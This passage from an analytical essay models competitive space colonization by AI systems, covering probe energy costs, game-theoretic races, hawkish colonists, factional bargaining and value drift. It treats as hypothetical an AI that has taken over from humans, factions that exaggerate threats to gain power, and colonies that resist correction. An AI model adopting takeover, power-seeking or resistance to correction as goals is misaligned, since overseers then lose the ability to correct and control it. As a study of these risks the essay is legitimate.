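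The numbers support the sceptics in one respect. The table shows the energy needed to launch a kilogram at various speeds, relative to the energy released by converting a kilogram of matter, and how far a probe would lag behind light after a billion light years.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Launch energy per kilogram, in kilograms of matter converted | Lag behind light |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 10 million years |
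| 99.9% | 21 | 1 million years |
| 99.99% | 70 | 100,000 years |
| 99.999% | 223 | 10,000 years |

Each extra nine in a probe's speed, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed, multiplies the energy needed by a little more than three and cuts the probe's lag behind light tenfold. Launching Armstrong and Sandberg's lightest probes, which brake without rockets, would take 24 minutes of the Sun's output at 99 per cent of light speed. At 99.999 per cent it would take about 15 hours, still a negligible part of what one star produces. Probes that brake with rockets would need much more. Even with a perfect rocket, a probe would have to set out with 14 times its landing mass at 99 per cent of light speed and about 450 times at 99.999 per cent. The calculation also ignores dust, which may make the highest speeds impossible.

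Whether the last step in the table is worth taking depends on whom the probe is racing. That step saves 90,000 years on a billion-year journey, which hardly changes how much of the universe a civilization can reach. But if two equally matched fleets are heading for the same star, the one that arrives a day earlier takes all of it. The two sides could keep using more resources to outpace each other until they reached a physical limit.

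In Sandberg's analysis, dust and radiation set a top speed, and once both sides reach it, extra energy gives neither an advantage. They might still send more probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one of theirs gets through and a rival's does not, which could use up any amount of matter. Otherwise, he found that the resources spent on speed would be very small compared with the space they open up. Even launching a probe with a hundred million times its rest energy would require harvesting a region only 464 times as wide as the one that powers a launch at 87 per cent of light speed.

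He allowed that an uncontrolled race could still waste a great deal, even if travel did not, through early wars or incentives to use resources before a rival takes them. Most of the value of the universe's resources may lie in using them in the very distant future, when the universe is colder and the same energy can do far more computation. He cited an estimate that using them too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰.

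Dai conceded that speed alone had not settled the matter, but argued that racers could also gain by sending more colony ships and armed escorts. How much is wasted would depend on how quickly a colony can turn a star into usable energy. If a colony can only collect its star's light as it shines, the frontier will have moved on before the colony can help much. If it can convert matter directly, perhaps by feeding small black holes, colonies far behind the first wave could still use whole stars to compete for new targets.

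Toby Ord appears to have written the most informed comment in the exchange. The writer had once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of the galaxy's resources, but had lowered that credence to about 30 per cent after spending some time on the question the year before. The writer noted that Hanson's papers never estimate how much would be lost. Their results are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, for instance if colonists used up most of the starlight emitted during the race, which is a tiny fraction of all the light those stars will ever emit.

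The comment gave several reasons to doubt a large loss. Each additional unit of energy adds less speed, faster ships need more shielding, and it is hard to use up a star's long-term energy quickly. Colonists could also reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, which leaves little time for a long evolutionary race. But it acknowledged that groups might waste a great deal by sending more and more ships to fight over each new system, and concluded that there were no strong arguments either way.

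*Relativistic Colonization*, an online essay, makes the most pessimistic case. It notes that Armstrong and Sandberg's probes do nothing for most of their journey. A better probe would collect material on the way, copy itself in flight and arrive at every part of a galaxy at once, instead of landing at one star and spreading out from there. The faster it travelled, the sooner it would reach fresh material. But a moving probe can only use that material by accelerating it to its own speed, which requires throwing other matter backwards. Latecomers would find the matter left behind much harder to use. On this view, competitors might burn a large part of the reachable universe's resources, and perhaps most of them, as rocket fuel.

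A commenter objected that picking up material in this way takes a huge amount of energy, and that a probe which swerves from star to star to go slightly faster would lose to one that flies straight. The essay's author replied that probes might stop rarely enough to average more than 90 per cent of the speed of light. Nobody in the discussion worked out an engine that could do this, so this evidence for waste is weaker than Sandberg's calculations against it.

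### A game for two galaxies

Dai also offered a simple model of the race. Two players each own half of Galaxy 1 and compete for Galaxy 2, which is the same size. Each burns some amount *c* of its half to pay for colonization, and wins a share of Galaxy 2 in proportion to what it burned. Player A therefore ends with

U = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B)

To find A's best choice, we set the rate at which U changes with c_A to zero, which gives

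c_B / (c_A + c_B)² = 1

If the players are alike, c_A equals c_B, so 1/(4c) = 1 and each burns 0.25. They split Galaxy 2 evenly and end with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to burn almost nothing, they would still have split it evenly but ended with nearly 1 each, so the contest wastes a quarter of the two galaxies' combined resources.

This result depends on the assumption that more spending always helps. Greenblatt's view is, in effect, that useful spending has a ceiling. If no player could usefully spend more than a millionth of a galaxy, each would spend that much and end with 0.999999 of a galaxy.

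The outcome also depends on the players' goals. If each player cares only about how far ahead of the other it is, A's best choice satisfies 2c_B / (c_A + c_B)² = 1, and each burns 0.5, everything it started with. Each ends with only half of Galaxy 2. If one player wants to own as much as possible and the other wants to be ahead, the first burns 0.22 and the second burns 0.44. A player that is content with 0.4 already has enough and does not compete, so its opponent can take all of Galaxy 2 by burning a tiny amount.

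| What the players want | A burns | B burns | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want to own as much as possible | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both want to be ahead | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A wants to own as much as possible, B wants to be ahead | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| A is content with 0.4, B wants to own as much as possible | 0 | almost 0 | 0.5 | almost 1.5 |

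The player that wants to be ahead takes two thirds of Galaxy 2 from an opponent that only wants to own as much as possible. It ends with less than it would have had if both players had shared the opponent's goal, but it controls more than its rival, and selection acts on control. The contented player gives up nothing it values, but it loses far more territory.

An AI that stays out of the race is in danger only if its opponent later tries to take its half of Galaxy 1. Under the contest formula used earlier, with *m* = 1 and no advantage for defenders, a player with 0.5 would survive an attack by one with 1.5 only a quarter of the time. If defenders have an advantage of 100, it would survive about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if it had raced its opponent to a draw. An AI that required only 95 per cent confidence of surviving could then stay out of the race.

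Now suppose a satiable player does expect an attack and wants the best chance of surviving it. In that formula, its chance depends on the ratio of its holdings to its rival's. If both players try to maximize this ratio, they will play exactly as if they cared only about being ahead. Each burns all of its original half and takes half of Galaxy 2, so together they burn a whole galaxy and then face each other with the same odds as before the race. This happens even if each AI needed less than half a galaxy.

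If attackers can overcome a small defender, the most exposed satiable agents are those that stay small because they do not expect rivals. An agent that expects rivals but refuses to do what the race requires, or that values a single object anyone can threaten, is also exposed. Satiable agents that fear rivals and will do what the race requires can keep pace with almost anyone, because they can use up whatever they do not need. Among AIs with satiable goals, competition would therefore favour the fearful and unscrupulous, even if none of them came to want territory for its own sake.

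## How expecting rivals could change an AI's goals directly

An AI with a satiable goal, such as owning a red car, could race for territory for billions of years without its goal changing. But fear of rivals might change what the AI or its successors want, even if no lineage outcompetes another. The AI might build colonists that want territory, because such colonists would make better soldiers. Factions that already want territory might gain power in the name of defence. An AI that spent long enough acquiring territory as a means to something else might come to value it for its own sake.

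### Colonists built to want territory

Bostrom's 2012 paper gives the main reason for an AI not to build such colonists. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so almost any agent has a reason to keep its final goals unchanged and to give the same goals to successors that will act for it.

Bostrom allows exceptions, and two of them could favour expansionist colonists. An agent may delete part of its goals if storing or processing that part uses more resources than it is likely to be worth. It may also adopt a new goal, such as keeping its promises, to impress others who can see what it wants. Bostrom doesn't discuss colonists, so applying these exceptions to them is an inference.

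Simpler goals would save very little. Shulman estimated that even the Eudaimonians' instructions would hardly slow a probe, and the goal of keeping a car red needs fewer instructions. Checking successors' goals could take more resources than storing them, which is why Carlsmith counted indifference to successors' values as an advantage. But an AI that wants its car to stay red isn't indifferent to those values. Colonists that want all the territory they can get are dangerous to it from the start, because they would want its star too.

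The founder could get the same behaviour from colonists that share its goals and carry an order to claim every system they reach until a certain date. The order would have to be a plan, not a final goal. A colonist that wanted only to claim as many systems as possible before the date would be willing to build faster successors that ignored the date. A colonist that expanded to protect the car would object, because successors that never stopped might endanger the car.

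Giving colonists limited powers could also help. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when to delegate decisions to an agent with different beliefs and values. To trust the agent with every possible decision, a person must in effect expect to agree with its beliefs and values once she learns them. If she limits the decisions it can make, delegating can be worthwhile without full agreement. A founder might therefore use territory-seeking colonists to claim empty systems. But it could hardly set such limits for a war with unknown aliens, the job for which it would most want fierce colonists.

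### When a taste for fighting pays

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) explains why a rational player might choose an irrational agent. A threat fails if the other side expects whoever made it to back down. Extortionists therefore send thugs and sadists to collect their money, and a government may conspicuously give authority to a military commander whose motives everyone knows. A firm that hires a debt collector makes itself unavailable to debtors who would plead with it. *The Art of Commitment*, also by Schelling, argues that persuading others you would fight abroad requires having that intention, "even deliberately acquiring" it.

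By the same reasoning, aliens might expect an AI with one red car to give up distant galaxies rather than risk a war, but they would not expect this of colonists that wanted the galaxies for themselves. Nobody seems to have published a model of this for space colonies, but economists have studied similar choices among countries.

Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* asks when a country benefits from a hawkish leader. They define a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what is at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war as the whole country would. In their example, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War destroys a tenth of each side's wealth, and the winner takes 40 per cent of the loser's.

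If both leaders are unbiased, with a bias of 1, there is no war. A leader with a bias of 3 would attack, so an unbiased neighbour pays 10 to prevent it, the amount it would lose on average in a war. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent war, and each country loses 10 on average. A hawkish leader therefore benefits a country only if the other side is willing and able to pay for peace. Where countries cannot pay each other, Jackson and Morelli find that ordinary citizens always prefer an unbiased leader.

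*Bargaining with a biased autocrat* (Krainin and Slinkman, 2017) extended the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, as AI colonists might. In this version, a country that can select its leader always selects one biased towards war, and war sometimes breaks out only after a substantial delay.

Choosing a hawkish leader is riskier when the future is uncertain. In Jackson and Morelli's second example, the winner of a war takes either 40 or 60 per cent of the loser's wealth, and the countries choose their leaders before they know which. A leader with a bias of 3 extracts a payment of 10 if the share is 40 per cent but starts a war if it is 60. A leader with a bias of 2 extracts 5 at 40 per cent and 10 at 60. With these numbers, the leader with a bias of 3 is the better choice only if the 40 per cent share is more than 80 per cent likely. An AI that builds its colonists hundreds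 of millions of years before contact would know far less about its rivals than these countries know about each other.

Evolution can also produce a taste for harming rivals. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, study a game that, in one version, works like a contest for resources. Each player decides how much to claim, and a player that claims *a* when its rival claims *b* receives

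a × (10 − a − b)

Earlier models found that evolution favours spite in this version. The stable players count a third of every loss to their rival as a gain to themselves. The game then gives these results:

| Players | First player receives | Second player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is spiteful | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Only the first is spiteful | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Both are spiteful | 9.4 | 9.4 |

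Spite helps a player because its rival knows that a spiteful player will claim more, so the rival claims less. But when both players are spiteful, both do worse than if neither were.

A player can get the same advantage without changing what it wants. If the first player could visibly commit to claiming 5 whatever happened, an ordinary rival's best reply would be to claim 2.5, and the first player would receive 12.5. DiGiovanni and colleagues found that once players can commit this way, spite is no longer the only stable outcome. If complicated thinking also takes resources, a simple fixed action wins in a single game. But when players face many different games and remembering a separate response to each takes a lot of resources, preferences such as spite become stable again.

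That last result may be the best argument for giving colonists new desires instead of orders. A founder can't foresee every kind of rival its colonies will meet, and one simple desire could cover cases that a long list of orders would miss. But the founder's own goal could also guide colonists in unforeseen cases, so the argument works only if colonists with that goal would be too easy to intimidate.

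These advantages depend on rivals knowing what a player wants. Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that under certain standard conditions, a secret contract with an agent cannot serve as a commitment. Koçkesen and Ok (2002) found a partial exception in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*. In their example, one player offers another either $1 or $5 out of $6, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The second player would take $1 over nothing, so it is offered $1. If it visibly hires an agent who is paid only for refusing low offers and accepting high ones, it gets $5. Koçkesen and Ok argue that hiring an agent can work even if the contract is secret, because nobody would pay for an agent just to accept $1.

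That exception probably fails in space. Long communication delays force every expanding civilization to let its colonists make their own decisions, so aliens could not judge the colonists' fierceness by their independence.

Before contact, then, a taste for fighting is dangerous to the founder and brings no strategic benefit. A message saying that the colonists were ruthless would prove little, because an AI with mild colonists could send the same one. After contact, the taste might help if aliens could inspect the colonists' minds or had seen them fight. A founder could therefore order its outposts to create hawkish commanders only when they saw rivals approaching. The outposts would have plenty of time to do this unless the rivals were quiet or travelled at almost the speed of light.

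The rival also has to learn about the hawk before it makes its own choice. In Dai's game with the button, Player A surrenders and has an expected value of 2. If A handed its move to an agent that cared only about A's victory, the agent would press the button without giving Player B a chance to back down, and A's expected value would fall to 1.8.

Suppose hawkish colonists would cut the AI's chance of losing everything on contact from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the chance of contact is 15 per cent, they reduce its overall chance of losing everything by about 1 in 1,300. The AI should not build them if they raise the chance of its colonies turning on it by more than that. It would also do better to give them a desire to punish invaders than a desire for more stars, since the desire to punish is enough to deter an attack. This kind of design would therefore tend to produce colonists that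 retaliate rather than Locusts.

Even a unified AI with fixed goals could decide, rightly or wrongly, to give its colonists different ones.

### Outside threats and factions

If several AIs share power after the takeover, fear of aliens could change the balance between them. This argument is also an inference. Suppose a Home faction with satiable goals owns 80 units of resources, and a Frontier faction that wants territory for its own sake owns 20. If nobody fears aliens, Home keeps its 80 units. Frontier invests 6 units in colonies, and that investment triples in value, leaving Frontier with 32 units, or 29 per cent of the total.

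Now suppose both factions believe that aliens are coming. Each puts 30 per cent of its resources into a joint fleet. Frontier runs the fleet because it knows the most about colonies, and it keeps whatever the fleet claims. The 30 units triple to 90, so Home ends up with 56 units and Frontier with 104, or 65 per cent of the total. Neither faction has changed its goals, but Frontier, the expansionist faction, now controls most of the territory.

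Frontier would also have more reason to start wars than the two factions have together. It owns 20 per cent of what is at risk but keeps all the gains, which gives it a bias of 5 in Jackson and Morelli's terms. In their first example, any leader with a bias above 1.5 wants to attack. Frontier would also benefit from exaggerating the alien threat, and Home would find this hard to disprove, because seeing no aliens is only weak evidence that there is no threat.

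A binding agreement to divide the colonies in proportion to what each side contributed would prevent all this. Home would end up with 128 units and Frontier with 32, the same shares they started with, and Frontier's bias would be 1. But nobody on Earth could enforce the agreement in another galaxy, so it would have to bind the fleet itself, perhaps through colonists built to serve both factions. Home also might not insist on a proportional split. Extra territory is worth almost nothing to Home, so it might give up the whole frontier in return for a reliable guarantee of its own star.

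Even a good agreement can shift power between factions that disagree about aliens. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties with different beliefs who build one machine to act for both. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Critch showed that a machine following such a policy must change the priority it gives each party over time, according to how well that party's beliefs predict what the machine observes. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) describes this as a contract that implicitly settles bets.

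Suppose the machine gives Home a weight of 0.8 and Frontier 0.2, and sends probes to find out whether planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life. Frontier thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they can, and Home thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. If the planets turn out to be habitable, the weights become

Home: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
Frontier: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

so the two factions now count equally. If the planets turn out to be barren, Frontier's share of the weight falls to about 6 per cent. Both sides would accept these terms at the start, because each expects to win the bet. *Servant of Many Masters* notes that the arrangement depends on both remaining willing to uphold it afterwards. An agreement on fixed shares would avoid the shift, but each faction would expect to do a little worse under it.

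The bet helps expansionists only if they are the ones who expect aliens. If Frontier wanted territory for its own sake and thought the universe was empty, evidence of aliens would shift weight to Home.

Fear between factions might also keep a divided AI from expanding at all. Bostrom suggests that a sole ruler unsure of its own stability might avoid developing technologies that would make rebellion easier, and self-copying probes are a likely example. A unified AI with fixed goals avoids this problem while it stays unified, but its colonies could become factions if their goals diverged.

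### Means that become ends

In the same 2025 talk, Carlsmith suggested that instrumental values can turn into terminal ones. Agents that begin to value useful things for their own sake may gain a competitive advantage, which creates a steady pressure towards Locust-like values. He mentioned this only briefly, and part of the mechanism is again selection. Whether a single AI without competitors could change in this way depends on how it learns.

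People's goals sometimes change in this way. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child and expects to value the child for its own sake, although they may not particularly like children yet.

For something similar to happen to an AI, experience would have to change its goals as well as its beliefs. A planner that stored its final goal separately and planned from it each time could expand for a billion years without coming to value expansion for its own sake. But some AIs might keep learning by strengthening whatever behaviour led to success, with no separate record of what the behaviour was for.

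That process would also have to reward territory itself, and distant aliens make this more likely. An outpost can't find out how well it has protected the car until somebody attacks. For hundreds of millions of years, it might be able to measure only how many systems it had claimed or fortified. A mind that wanted safety and a mind that wanted territory would then score equally well, so learning would not favour the first. This is an inference from how such learning works, and nobody has tested it over anywhere near that long.

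An AI that foresaw the problem could try to prevent it by comparing its colonies with a stored original, or by training them on cases in which taking more territory makes the car less safe. Bostrom's argument gives it a reason to do so. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to support Bostrom, finding that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires even if they are picked at random. But that bias can be outweighed, and an agent can also fail to notice that its desires are changing.

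*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the idea that rational agents must tend to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it never neglects a required means to a goal it has at the time. If this is right, a colony that drifted from protecting the car to wanting territory would not be making a mistake about means and ends. However, the argument gives the founder no reason to let its colonies drift. While the founder still cares about the car, keeping them loyal usually makes the car safer.

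This change can't happen if an AI's goals really are fixed, but the AI in the scenario got its goals from training, and neither it nor its colonies would necessarily stop learning after the takeover. If a colony did come to want territory for its own sake, it would have the same reason to resist correction that its founder had to prevent the change.
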